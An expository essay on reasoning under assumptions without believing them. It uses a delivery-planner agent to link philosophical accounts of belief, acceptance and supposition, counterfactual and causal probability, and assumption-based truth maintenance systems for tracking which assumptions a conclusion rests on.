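# Reasoning under assumptions without coming to believe them

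## Supposing something without believing it

To suppose something is to take it as true for the sake of reasoning, without believing it. Mathematicians suppose the opposite of what they want to prove and look for a contradiction. A family planning a picnic supposes it will rain and works out where everyone would sit. Supposing lets people draw conclusions about situations that have not happened and may never happen. But a conclusion drawn under a supposition reads exactly like one about the actual world, and logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on keeping the two apart. This is now a practical problem for software agents, which plan by working through hypothetical cases and then save some of their conclusions.

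Take a delivery planner, an agent that assigns routes to orders. Its records hold these facts:

- The bridge was open at 08:00.
- The north route crosses the bridge and takes 40 minutes.
- The south route avoids the bridge and takes 65 minutes.
- Order 17 leaves at 12:15 and is due at 13:00.

These records are the planner's *authoritative store*, the persistent record that an agent treats as its beliefs and acts on. On an ordinary day the planner sends order 17 by the north route, and the van arrives at 12:55 with five minutes to spare.

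To check how fragile that plan is, the planner now supposes A, "the bridge is closed from 12:00". A is an *assumption*, a premise that the planner explicitly marks as supposed and that no evidence has established. Under A, a van leaving at 12:15 cannot cross, so it takes the south route and arrives at 13:20, twenty minutes late. A *hypothetical context* is the bounded piece of reasoning in which A holds, together with everything the planner derives there. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the planner has learned that a closure would make this delivery late.

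Then the session ends, and the planner saves "order 17 will be late". A later session reads the store, finds a late order and notifies the customer, although nobody has observed a closure. This is called a *leak*, which happens when an assumption, or a conclusion that depends on one, enters the authoritative store as if it were established.

K stands for the facts in the store and L for "order 17 will be late". The planner showed that K and A together entail L, which logicians write as K, A ⊢ L. It then saved L, but L does not follow from K alone. The planner had established only the conditional "if A, then L". The arithmetic contains no error, and a consistency check would not help much, since the only observation of the bridge dates from 08:00 and L contradicts none of the four facts. Saving L is a mistake even if the bridge does close at noon, because the customer then gets a correct message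 only by luck.

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It computes each reply from the text in front of it and from weights that training has fixed. An agent built on such a model has persistent memory because the surrounding software saves notes in files or a database and adds some of them to the text the model reads in a later session. The later session has only what those notes say about the earlier one, so if a note leaves out that the agent was only supposing something, the later session has no record of that.

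### Belief, acceptance and supposition

Philosophers have a fairly developed account of the distinction the planner missed, though they developed it for people. *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (L. Jonathan Cohen, 1992) distinguishes believing that p from accepting that p. For Cohen, to believe that p is to be disposed to feel it true that p when one considers the matter. To accept that p is to adopt a policy of using p as a premise when settling some practical or theoretical question, which a person can do without feeling that p is true. People can choose to accept something, but they can't choose to believe it. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston remarks that if he tried to make himself believe right away that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he would not know which button to push.

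The standard example is a lawyer who, in Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* (2004), accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent but does not believe it. She assumes he is innocent when preparing the case, but need not assume it when deciding whether to lend him money.

Cohen treated belief as entirely a matter of feeling that something is so. Alston thinks this is too narrow and lists six tendencies instead. Someone who believes that p tends to say yes when asked whether p, to feel that p is so when considering it, to believe what seems to follow from p, to use p as a premise, to be surprised on learning that p is false, and to act in ways that would be appropriate if p were true. Someone who accepts that p has the same tendencies except the feeling, but tends to accept, rather than believe, what seems to follow from p.

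We can describe what a saved sentence does in a delivery planner without settling whether software feels anything. Once "order 17 will be late" is in the authoritative store, the planner gives it as the answer when a dispatcher asks, draws further conclusions from it, uses it as a premise and sends messages based on it. These behaviors cover most of Alston's list, so the sentence functions as a belief once saved, whatever it was before. The distinctions can rest on what counts as a reason for holding the attitude and what the attitude then permits, but they cannot rest on inner conviction.

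A belief needs stricter reasons than a supposition, but it can be relied on in more contexts. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, argues that a rational belief responds to evidence for or against its truth, regardless of any practical advantage in holding it. Someone who believes in the morning that the house has a roof does not stop believing it by evening because it has become inconvenient. Sanders also takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman the point that people can combine their beliefs into one overall view. Conclusions from different hypothetical contexts cannot be combined this way. If the planner supposes a closed bridge in one run and a broken-down van in another, the results describe two different afternoons, and combining them would not accurately describe either one.

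Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that belief understood in this way cannot be the only thing that guides practical reasoning. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is equally relevant. In one of his cases, a man is planning a construction project and does not know whether he can afford to do it all at once. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of costs. In deciding whether to split the work, he takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range. If he were offered a bet on the actual total, he would reason differently. His evidence is the same in both situations, but underestimating the total is much worse than overestimating it when he is planning the project, while the two errors are equally bad when he is betting.

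Bratman describes five sources of such pressure. One is that a mistake in one direction can be worse than a mistake in the other. The others are the need to simplify one's reasoning, the needs of cooperation, special ties to other people, and the preconditions of planning anything. A man whose close friend is accused of a crime may take the friend's innocence for granted when writing a dinner invitation, but think it wrong to do so on the jury.

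In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri doubts that these cases need a separate attitude. As he reconstructs the case, the builder believes that top-of-range costs are unlikely but possible and that they would put him in deep financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. These beliefs and this goal explain his caution, and calling it acceptance only adds a label. Paglieri may well be right about the psychology. The dispute matters less for an agent's records, because on both accounts the builder should not record "the project will cost the maximum" as a belief. Paglieri's account suggests a better entry, that the maximum is possible and the builder could not pay it. Similarly, the planner could have recorded that a closure after noon would make order 17 twenty minutes late.

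Supposition requires less than belief or acceptance. Cohen, quoted by Sanders, called it "an inherently temporary act of imagination". In Sanders's example, Sue is deciding on a holiday. She supposes that she goes to Indonesia and concludes that she would surf there; she supposes that she goes to Japan and concludes that she would eat sushi there. She doesn't believe that she will go to either country, and she hasn't resolved to plan on either trip. A supposition may even contradict what the reasoner believes. Someone who supposes a proposition isn't committed to using it after that line of thought ends. Sanders distinguishes this from acceptance, which involves some resolve to keep reasoning from the proposition in the context that called for it.

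The border between accepting and supposing is less settled than the border between either of them and believing. For Alston, to accept that p is to regard it as true, and someone who merely adopts a working hypothesis takes no stand on its truth. He imagines the captain of a defending football team who must line up his players before the other side moves. The captain may accept that the quarterback will call a particular play, or he may only assume it so as to have something to act on. Sanders, by contrast, allows a person to accept for practical purposes something that she rationally believes to be false. If Sanders is right, acceptances can conflict with beliefs just as suppositions can, and an agent that saves them needs to save the context along with them. (Readers who go to the literature should also know that Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher in this debate, uses "acceptance" for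 a broad family that includes belief and supposition alike.)

For practical purposes the three come out as follows.

| Attitude | What supports it | What it permits | In the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Evidence that it is true | Use as a premise and a basis for action in any context | The bridge was open at 08:00 |
| Acceptance | Evidence, or practical reasons in a context | Use as a premise and a basis for action in that context | The bridge will still be open when the van reaches it |
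| Supposition | Interest in what would follow | Conclusions that hold if the supposition does | The bridge is closed from 12:00 |

The middle row is easy to overlook. None of the four facts concerns the state of the bridge after noon, so the forecast of 12:55 also goes beyond the evidence. The planner assumes, without having observed it, that a bridge open at 08:00 stays open. This assumption is sensible, since nobody could dispatch a van without it.

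A supposition can still lead to action. After finding that a closure would make order 17 twenty minutes late, the planner might well ask for a fresh report on the bridge at 11:45. The request is justified because the planner believes that the bridge might close and that order 17 would be late if it did. Telling the customer that the order *will* be late would not be justified, because the planner does not believe that.

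False entries also do damage that doesn't show up in any message. In the version of the essay he reprinted in 1999, Bratman models agents with limited resources who work from partial plans. Those plans have to be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, and this requirement rules out some options before the agent compares them. If the planner's store contains "order 17 will be late", a plan that delivers order 17 on time conflicts with a recorded belief, so the planner may discard the north route without weighing it.

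### Four requirements

An agent that supposes things and also keeps a lasting record needs, at a minimum, the following.

1. **Assumptions are explicit.** The planner marks A as supposed when it introduces A.
2. **Conclusions keep their dependence on assumptions.** Wherever "order 17 will be late" goes, A goes with it, for instance in a label that lists the assumptions sufficient to derive it.
3. **Nothing hypothetical enters the store automatically.** The end of a session, or the writing of a summary, does not turn the contents of a hypothetical context into records.
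4. **Admission needs separate evidence.** Before L becomes a belief, an admission gate asks for something other than the derivation from A, such as a closure notice or a driver's report.

The planner met the first requirement but failed the other three, and meeting any one of those would probably have prevented the message to the customer. If the sentence had included A, the later session could have seen that it was the answer to a what-if question. If saving had required a deliberate step or a closure notice, the sentence would most likely not have been stored. The overlap is useful because each safeguard can fail. The later session might ignore a label, and a gate that accepts the planner's own derivation as evidence will let L through.

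*5W1H+Which* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for indexing business records that includes close counterparts of all four. It treats a what-if question as an isolated branch whose simulated outputs must not automatically enter the factual store. Each item has a field for its epistemic status, which distinguishes source assertions, observations, plans, inferences and hypotheses, and a separate field for whether anyone has validated it. The motivating case is a service that runs on a company's own server this year and is due to move to the cloud next year. If software updated the recorded location because of the migration plan, it would record an intention as a fact. The design is so far only a proposal, without experiments, so it shows that the requirements can be written as a specification but not how much they help.

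A sceptic will say that if depending on an assumption keeps a conclusion out of the store, the store should be empty, because every belief depends on some assumption. The 08:00 entry depends on a working camera or an honest driver, the 40-minute figure depends on today's journey being like past ones, and the forecast of 12:55 depends on the bridge staying in place.

The premise of the objection is true, but the requirements ask only that the record show what kind of support an item has, not that the item be certain. Suppose a flood forecast gives a 70 per cent chance that the bridge will close by noon. Then "a closure by noon is 70 per cent likely" belongs in the store, with the forecast as its support. A remains a supposition even though it is now more likely than not, because the planner opened it to see what would follow. The 08:00 observation is still an observation, though it has become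 a poor guide to the afternoon. A single confidence number cannot record these differences, so Liu and colleagues want a passage that mixes a plan, an observation and a conjecture to be split into separate claims instead of scored as one. They also observe that formal reasoning guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that the premises are true.

The objection still has some force against the first requirement, because people and programs rely on more assumptions than they could ever list. Bratman describes a soldier in a war zone who writes in a letter that he doubts he will live through the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there to carry it out, because he could not plan otherwise. Much of what anyone takes for granted is like this, but most of it is never stated. A requirement to make assumptions explicit can cover those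 an agent introduces on purpose, as the planner introduced A, and a few standing ones that a designer thinks likely to fail. A good candidate is the assumption that the bridge is still open four hours after anyone last looked, which takes only one line to record.

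## What else holds once something is supposed

When the planner worked out that a closed bridge would make order 17 twenty minutes late, it also assumed that the south road was passable. If a storm closed the bridge, the same storm may have flooded that road, and the van might not arrive at all. If a crew closed the bridge to repaint it, the south road is probably dry. The supposition "the bridge is closed from 12:00" is consistent with either cause. A reasoner who supposes something therefore also has to choose which of its other beliefs to keep, and the answer often depends on that choice.

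### The Ramsey test and the closest worlds

The usual starting point is a footnote that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. He wrote that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither knows whether p is true, they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue about q on that basis. This became the *Ramsey test*, under which you accept "if p then q" when supposing p leads you to accept q. In 1968 Robert Stalnaker extended the test to suppositions the reasoner believes to be false. The reasoner adds p, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires without giving up p, and then checks whether q holds.

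Consistency alone doesn't determine which beliefs to keep under a supposition. Say the planner believes that there is no storm today, that nobody has scheduled work on the bridge, and that the bridge closes only for storms or scheduled work. If it then supposes that the bridge is closed, it can restore consistency by dropping any one of these beliefs. It should worry about flooding if it drops the first, but doesn't need to if it drops the second.

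Stalnaker and David Lewis approached the problem by comparing possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* gives the received version, on which "If it had been the case that p, it would have been the case that q" is true at a world when q is true at all the closest worlds where p is true. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world. His *selection function* σ takes a world w and a proposition p and returns the closest world to w where p is true, so the conditional is true at w exactly when q is true at σ(w, p). If p is true at w, σ(w, p) is w itself. Lewis did not assume a single closest world. Suppose two closed-bridge worlds are equally close to ours and the south road floods in only one of them. Lewis can treat "the road would have flooded" and "the road would not have flooded" as both false, while Stalnaker has to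 make one of them true.

Neither theory is much use to a planner until someone decides what makes one world closer than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers first developed similarity accounts to study the logic of counterfactuals, not to determine which ones are true. In 1975 Kit Fine raised a well-known difficulty for these accounts with the sentence "had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". The sentence seems true, but a world where Nixon presses the button and nothing happens, because someone has disconnected the switch, looks far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Pearl (2013) replies in *Structural counterfactuals* that nobody needs to disconnect a switch for Nixon to press the button, so the smallest change that makes the supposition true leaves the switch alone. Lewis gave an account of which similarities matter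 most, and Kment offers several counterexamples to it.

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses Lewis's conditionals to verify systems of interacting agents, with the similarity relation as an input, so engineers can specify closeness themselves. In the paper's example, an applicant who gets no job offer should know that a different application would have succeeded. Run A of the system is at least as close to the actual run as run B if every change from the actual run in A also occurs in B. If someone applied for an IT job when the recruiter wanted someone in sales, they can conclude that applying for sales would have worked, because the closest run with a sales application leaves the recruiter's preference unchanged. A relation that ignored the recruiter's preference would imply that almost any application might have succeeded.

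### "Is closed" and "had been closed"

Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Pearl explains that in the first case people keep the fact that Kennedy was killed and treat Oswald's innocence as new evidence. In the second, they imagine history replayed with Oswald not shooting, and they leave open whether Kennedy dies.

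Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish *indicative* from *subjunctive* supposition, named after the grammatical moods. Someone who supposes p in the indicative works out what she would expect if she learned that p. Someone who supposes p in the subjunctive works out how things would be if p were true, whether or not she knew it, as if a "local miracle" or an ideal intervention had brought p about.

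The two can differ even without probabilities. Suppose the planner learns from a garbled message that at least one of the two routes was open at 11:00, but not which one. If it then learns that the bridge was closed at 11:00, it can infer that the south road was open. If instead a crew closes the bridge at noon, the planner can infer nothing about the south road, because the bridge may have been the only route open at 11:00. Logicians call the first operation *revision* and the second *update*. Eva and colleagues explain that both make a minimal change, but revision keeps the whole body of beliefs as similar as possible, while update makes the smallest change separately in each world that the reasoner has not ruled out.

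Grammar doesn't reliably show which kind of supposition a speaker means. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) mentions a sentence to the effect that the King would have been at his castle if its flag had been flying. The sentence is subjunctive, but raising a flag does not bring a king home, so it makes sense only if the flag is evidence of where he is.

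Treating indicative supposition as pretended learning also needs some care. *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* discusses the idea that to suppose something is to reason as one would if one believed it. Sentences like "it's raining but I don't believe it" are a problem for this idea, because people can suppose them but can't sensibly believe them. The planner has good reason to suppose that the bridge is closed and that it doesn't believe so, since deliveries can go wrong when it doesn't know about a closure. It should then treat the closure as true without also supposing that it has found out about it.

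### One closure, three probabilities

The planner now knows that a storm (S) has probability 0.1 on any afternoon. The bridge closes (A) with probability 0.9 in a storm and 0.05 otherwise. The south road floods (F) with probability 0.6 in a storm and 0.02 otherwise. Closing the bridge has no effect on flooding, so the two are connected only through the weather.

Suppose first that the planner learns that the bridge is closed. The rule for learning is conditional probability:

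P(F | A) = P(F and A) / P(A)

The bridge is closed with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. Storms account for 0.09 of that, so when the planner learns that the bridge is closed, they should raise the probability of a storm from 0.1 to 2/3. The probability of flooding is then 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.41.

Suppose instead that the transport authority that runs the planner also controls the bridge, and is thinking of closing it for maintenance whatever the weather. Pearl writes do(A) for an *intervention*, which makes A true from outside and disconnects it from its usual causes. Because the weather is the only common cause here, the probability of flooding after an intervention is

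P(F | do(A)) = P(F | A, S) × P(S) + P(F | A, not-S) × P(not-S)

which comes to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.078, or about 0.08. One could write the conditional probability as the same sum, with P(S | A) in place of P(S). The authority's decision reveals nothing about the weather, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.1.

Lewis proposed a third operation, *imaging*, in 1976. To image on A, the reasoner moves the probability of each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true. For every world w where A is true,

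Pᴬ(w) = P(w) + the sum of P(w′) over all worlds w′ where A is false and whose closest A-world is w

and every world where A is false ends up with probability 0. The most likely afternoon in the example has no storm, an open bridge and a dry road, with probability 0.84. Conditioning discards that afternoon and scales up the ones that remain. Imaging moves its probability to an afternoon with a closed bridge, and if the closest such afternoon has the same weather and the same road, the road stays dry. Repeating this for every open-bridge world gives 0.078 again.

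Whether imaging agrees with intervention depends on how one measures closeness. Pearl notes that they agree if worlds with the same history count as equally close and equally close worlds receive probability in proportion to what they had before. Gebharter and colleagues show that a more general form of imaging, in which a world can split its probability among several others, can reproduce ordinary conditioning. In the planner's case, conditioning would give 0.41 again.

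Finally, suppose the afternoon is over, the bridge stayed open, and the planner asks whether the south road would have been flooded if the bridge had been closed. Conditional probability gives no answer because its formula divides by P(A), which is now 0. Pearl uses a *structural model*, which has background variables U that the model does not explain, other variables V, and a function for each variable in V that determines its value from the rest. To evaluate "Y would be y had X been x" in a situation u, Pearl replaces the equation for X with the constant x and solves the altered model for Y. When the reasoner does not know the situation exactly, the calculation takes three steps.

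1. **Abduction** updates the background on the evidence. An open bridge makes a storm less likely, and its probability falls from 0.1 to (0.1 × 0.1) / 0.865, or about 0.012.
2. **Action** replaces the equation for the bridge with "closed". The storm no longer determines whether the bridge is closed.
3. **Prediction** runs the altered model forward. The probability of flooding is 0.6 × 0.012 + 0.02 × 0.988, or about 0.03.

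Without abduction, the answer would be 0.08 again, because the planner would have ignored what the open bridge implied about the weather. If the planner also knew that the south road stayed dry all afternoon, the answer would be 0, since closing the bridge cannot flood the road.

| Supposition | Probability of a storm | Probability of flooding | When the planner needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner learns that the bridge is closed | 0.67 | 0.41 | Choosing a route after a closure notice |
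| The authority closes the bridge | 0.10 | 0.08 | Deciding whether to schedule maintenance |
| The bridge was open but had been closed | 0.01 | 0.03 | Reviewing the afternoon's decisions |

All three contexts contain the same assumption, "the bridge is closed". If the planner saves only those words next to "flooding: 0.41", it may use the number in a later session to argue against maintenance, wrongly treating a closure for repainting as a cause of floods. A hypothetical context therefore has to record the kind of supposition as well as its content and, for a counterfactual, which observations the planner kept. The kind of supposition also matters in decision theory, where Eva and colleagues trace the dispute between the evidential and causal theories to the question of which kind people should use to evaluate their options. Pearl sides with the causal theory and calculates an action's expected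 utility from what would happen if someone performed it.

### Five kinds of branch in CG-World

*CG-World* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds similar distinctions into a dataset for training world models, systems that predict how a scene will change. The dataset draws on computer-graphics production files, which contain the position and motion of the objects in a scene as well as the finished video. It has about 850,000 segments, each one to five seconds long, and a labelling scheme that sorts possible courses of events into five kinds of branch.

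A *factual* branch records what happened. An *observational intervention* changes how one views the scene, but not the events. For the planner, this might mean using a different bridge camera. An *action intervention* starts from the same state and changes what someone does, such as sending a van by the south route. A *mechanism intervention* changes one or a few of the variables that govern how things behave, such as friction. The planner might change the rule for closing the bridge so that it closes at a lower wind speed. A *strict counterfactual* starts from a fully recorded course of actual events, changes an action, state or mechanism, and keeps the background conditions and all other mechanisms the same. The planner might consider this same afternoon with the bridge closed.

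Cai and colleagues call a branch strictly counterfactual only if it starts from the facts of a particular case, preserves the background conditions, carries out an alternative intervention, and records the effect on that individual case. Preserving the background conditions is much easier in a simulation than outside one. A simulator can rerun a scene with the same hidden conditions, whereas the planner can only estimate them. In Pearl's medical example, no experiment can directly measure what fraction of the patients who recovered with a treatment would not have recovered without it, because nobody can test the same patient both ways.

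The branching part of the dataset covers only the handling of containers on a desktop. It has 1,000 families of branches, and the branches in each family share a starting point. These include 100,000 observational interventions and 10,000 strict counterfactuals, half of them changing an action and half a mechanism. About 9 per cent of this material comes from earlier versions of real projects, and software generated the rest. Cai and colleagues warn that the recorded states include stylized motion and the quirks of particular physics engines, so people should not treat them as measurements of the physical world. Their experiments on video generation, action prediction and robot control do not compare training with and without the branch labels, so any benefit from the labels is unknown.

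The scheme also has no branch for learning that something is true. This makes sense for a dataset that stores scenes rather than beliefs about them. Moving a camera is different from getting news about the bridge. The planner would need to add a branch for learning, because none of the existing five would give it 0.41.

### Whether one rule is enough

Gebharter and colleagues argue that one causal model can support every kind of supposition. In their example, Alice supposes that the fire alarm in her office goes off. In her model, a fire has a probability of 0.005, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.98 if there is a fire and 0.15 otherwise. If she supposes the alarm in the indicative, the probability of a fire rises to 0.032. If she supposes it in the subjunctive, she deletes the arrow from fire to alarm, and the probability stays at 0.005. Either way, the probability of an evacuation,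 which is an effect of the alarm, is 0.98. The same model also handles *partial* suppositions, where Alice raises the probability of the alarm to 0.8, for example, rather than 1. Gebharter and colleagues consider it an advantage of their account that one model yields such different rules. This is a good reason to give an agent a single causal model, but the agent still has to know whether to delete the arrow.

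A more ambitious proposal is to use imaging for everything. It is attractive mainly because imaging works even when the reasoner is certain that the supposition is false, where conditional probability is undefined. Ramsey also applied his idea, in his notes, to both "if I eat the cake" and "if you had eaten the cake". But a planner that has just read a closure notice should put flooding at 0.41, and imaging with the weather held fixed gives 0.08. Redefining closeness could give 0.41, but the planner would then need one measure for learning and another for intervening, and would still have to record which one it used.

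Eva and colleagues report an argument by Friedman and Halpern that revision and update do not differ deeply, because adding times to propositions turns a changing world into a static one. "Closed at 11:00" and "closed at noon" become two separate facts. Eva and colleagues find this persuasive for changes of belief but think the distinction is still useful for supposition. They compared rules for plain belief with rules for probability, counting a proposition as believed when it is probable enough. They found conditions under which revision agrees with conditioning and update agrees with imaging, but apparently none that would reconcile an indicative rule with a subjunctive one. This makes it unlikely that indicative and subjunctive rules are the same rule in different notation, but it does not rule out every unification, because the result covers only one representative theory of each type,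 including the simplest version of imaging.

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, think that two kinds are too few. If a student skipped a revision class and failed, one can ask whether they would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, or if someone had observed them attending. Both questions are counterfactual, but the second involves no intervention. Park and colleagues put the actual world and the alternative into a single probability space and let the modeler decide how much the two share, whereas in Pearl's three steps the two worlds share all the background conditions by definition.

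The choice affects the planner's numbers. Suppose again that the bridge was open, and that we want the probability of flooding on an alternative afternoon when the planner had seen it closed. If the two afternoons share only their weather, the probability of a storm is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.043), or about 0.17, and the probability of flooding is about 0.12. If they share nothing, the probability of flooding is 0.41. If they share everything, the probability is undefined, because the bridge cannot be open on one afternoon and closed on the other.

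Pearl's approach avoids this extra choice. He also notes that people agree about counterfactuals quickly and uniformly, and takes this as a sign that they share a compact and highly structured model of the world, though he grants that the evidence on whether people reason with structural models is mixed. But his approach covers fewer sentences. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) acknowledges that it excludes suppositions of the form "had X been x₁ or x₂", which closest-world theories can evaluate, and he uses imaging to define them. Suppose the planner asks whether order 17 would have been late had the bridge closed at noon or at one. A closure at noon would have made it late, but by one the van would already have arrived, so the planner has to decide how likely each closing time would have been.

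## Recording which assumptions a conclusion rests on

A van that leaves at 12:15 arrives late if the bridge closes. From the late arrival, the planner might conclude that the customer's loading bay will be empty at 13:00, that the forklift reserved for order 17 will stand idle, and that another driver could use it. The bridge appears in none of these conclusions, but they all depend on the assumption that it closes. Someone working on paper can turn back to the line where they made the assumption. A program with thousands of conclusions and dozens of assumptions needs a faster way to find the right one, and programmers have built *truth maintenance systems* for this purpose since the late 1970s.

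### Dividing the work

A program with a truth maintenance system has two parts. The *reasoner* contains the knowledge of the subject and draws the conclusions. In the planner, this is the part that works with routes and clock times. Whenever it draws a conclusion, it sends the truth maintenance system a *justification*, which consists of the conclusion and the statements it came from:

bridge closed from 12:00, departure at 12:15 ⇒ the van takes the south route

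The truth maintenance system collects the justifications and works out which statements hold, given everything it has received so far. It treats each statement as a single symbol. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives the example of a reasoner that derives Q(a) from P(a) and the rule that every P is a Q. The reasoner has to match the P in the rule with the P in the fact. The truth maintenance system treats the fact, the rule and the conclusion as three unrelated symbols, and records only that the third holds if the first two do. The same system can therefore serve a circuit analyser or a delivery planner, but it can't detect a bad inference in either.

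Programmers first wanted these records to shorten searches. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, imagines a program that has added a hundred statements to its store, one at a time, and runs into a contradiction when it adds the next. A simple method is to remove the hundredth statement and try again, then the ninety-ninth, and so on, even if the third statement is at fault. If the program has recorded what each conclusion came from, it can go straight to the statements that led to the contradiction. This second method is called *dependency-directed backtracking*, and Stallman and Sussman described it in 1977.

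### Doyle's single context

*Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) begins its account of these systems with Jon Doyle's 1978 MIT master's thesis, a version of which Doyle published in 1979. In Doyle's system, every statement is either *in*, meaning that the program currently believes it, or *out*. A statement that is out need not be false, since its negation may also be out. A justification lists some statements that must be in and, optionally, some that must be out. Requiring statements to be out makes defaults possible. For example, the planner could justify "the bridge stays open until 13:00" by requiring that the 08:00 observation be in and that "the bridge is closed from 12:00" be out.

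To find out what a closure would do, the planner has to bring A in, which puts the forecast of 12:55 out and brings "a 12:15 departure arrives late" in. While the planner explores the closure, the late arrival has the same status as the length of the north route. The planner can follow the justifications back to A, but the status alone does not separate what it supposes from what it believes. Everything that is in belongs to a single current context.

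De Kleer explains why this makes it awkward to suppose things. The program can't compare two solutions side by side, because only one can be in at a time. If two assumptions conflict, it can work with only one of them at a time, although the conclusions from each may be useful. Going back is also hard, because the only direct way to change an assumption is to introduce a contradiction, which the program can't remove afterwards. A programmer can save a snapshot of every status and restore it later, but results from one snapshot don't easily carry over to another.

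de Kleer ran into these problems while writing programs to troubleshoot electronic circuits. One of them assumed that every component worked, predicted how the circuit should behave and compared the predictions with measurements. A mismatch meant that at least one of the components behind that prediction was faulty. The program therefore had to know which assumptions lay behind each prediction, and it had to keep conflicting predictions in its store at the same time. He grants that the older design suits a program that needs only one solution, and that his own costs extra when a few solutions would do.

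### What a label contains

His alternative is the *assumption-based* truth maintenance system, or ATMS. It labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The planner no longer has to bring A in to reason about a closure, and it can reason about closed and open bridges in the same store because every conclusion is labeled with its own assumptions.

The example needs two more assumptions. B is "the bridge stays open until 13:00", and C is "truck 2 is repaired by 11:00". If C holds, order 17 can leave at 11:15 instead of the scheduled 12:15. The travel times and the due time are *premises*, which hold without any assumption.

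Write J for all the justifications recorded so far, premises included. A statement n holds under an assumption set E if E, J ⊢ n. An assumption set is a *nogood* if it leads to a contradiction in the same way. {A, B} is a nogood, since the bridge can't be closed from 12:00 and also open until 13:00. The *label* of n is a list of assumption sets with four properties:

1. It is *sound*, so n holds under every set in the label.
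2. It is *complete*, so every consistent set under which n holds either is in the label or contains a set that is.
3. It is *consistent*, so no set in the label is a nogood.
4. It is *minimal*, so no set in the label contains another.

The planner's labels come out as follows.

| Statement | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The north route takes 40 minutes | {{}} | Premise |
| The bridge is closed from 12:00 | {{A}} | Assumption |
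| A 12:15 departure arrives late | {{A}} | Only the south route is left, and it arrives at 13:20 |
| Order 17 can arrive by 13:00 | {{B}, {C}} | The north route from 12:15 arrives at 12:55, and the south route from 11:15 arrives at 12:20 |

Order 17 can also arrive on time under {B, C}, by taking the north route at 11:15. The label omits {B, C} because either B or C alone is enough.

The label {{}} contains the empty set, so a statement with this label needs no assumptions and holds in every context. The label {} is empty, which means the system has found no consistent set of assumptions under which the statement holds. When the planner in the first section saved its conclusion about order 17 without A, it in effect replaced {{A}} with {{}} and turned the conclusion into a premise.

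With correct labels, the planner can check whether a statement belongs to a hypothetical context by looking for a set in the statement's label that is a subset of the context's assumptions. In the context {A, C}, the bridge closes but truck 2 is ready. {A} is a subset of {A, C}, so a 12:15 departure arrives late. {C} is also a subset, so order 17 can still arrive by 13:00. In the context {A}, neither {B} nor {C} is a subset, so the planner can't conclude that the order can arrive by 13:00. A failed test shows only that no recorded derivation reaches that conclusion, so the planner can't use it to conclude that the order will be late.

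Computers can do this test very quickly. de Kleer stores each set as a row of bits, one for each assumption. With the order A, B, C, the context {A, C} is 101 and {C} is 001. The program flips the context's bits to get 010 and compares that with 001. No position has a 1 in both, so {C} is a subset of the context. {B} is 010, which shares a 1 with the flipped context, so {B} is not a subset.

He also separates the decision to assume something from the thing assumed, and allows several assumptions to support the same statement. This lets the planner make one assumption that treats the closure as news and another that treats it as an order. Both support "the bridge is closed" and lead to the south route. Only the first supports the 41 per cent chance of flooding, so that figure's label would keep it out of an argument about maintenance.

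### Updating a label

The reasoner sends justifications one at a time, and each can change many labels. When a new justification for n arrives, the system follows these steps.

1. **Combine.** It takes the label of each antecedent and picks one assumption set from each, in every possible way.
2. **Take unions.** It merges each selection into a single set. If the antecedents have labels L₁ to Lₘ, the result is every set E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₘ with each Eᵢ taken from Lᵢ. It adds these to the sets already in n's label.
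3. **Remove supersets.** It deletes any set that contains another set in the list.
4. **Remove nogoods.** It deletes any set that contains a known nogood.
5. **Propagate.** If the label has changed, it repeats the process for every statement that has n as an antecedent. If n is the contradiction itself, the sets become nogoods, and the system removes them and their supersets from every label.

Suppose the planner first finds that order 17 could take the north route at 11:15. This uses B and C, so "order 17 can arrive by 13:00" gets the label {{B, C}}. Next it finds that the north route from 12:15 is also fast enough. The list becomes {{B, C}, {B}}, and step 3 reduces it to {{B}}. When the planner finds the south route from 11:15, the label becomes {{B}, {C}}. Finding the three routes in any other sequence would have produced the same label.

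Then the planner draws a conclusion from two statements that rest on different assumptions. If a 12:15 departure arrives late, and order 17 can still arrive by 13:00, then changing the departure time would save the delivery. The antecedents have the labels {{A}} and {{B}, {C}}, so the unions are {A, B} and {A, C}. Neither contains the other, but {A, B} is a nogood, so the conclusion's label is {{A, C}}. This is correct because the delivery needs saving only if the bridge closes, and then it can be saved only if truck 2 is ready. Until the reasoner reports that A and B conflict, the label also contains {A, B}.

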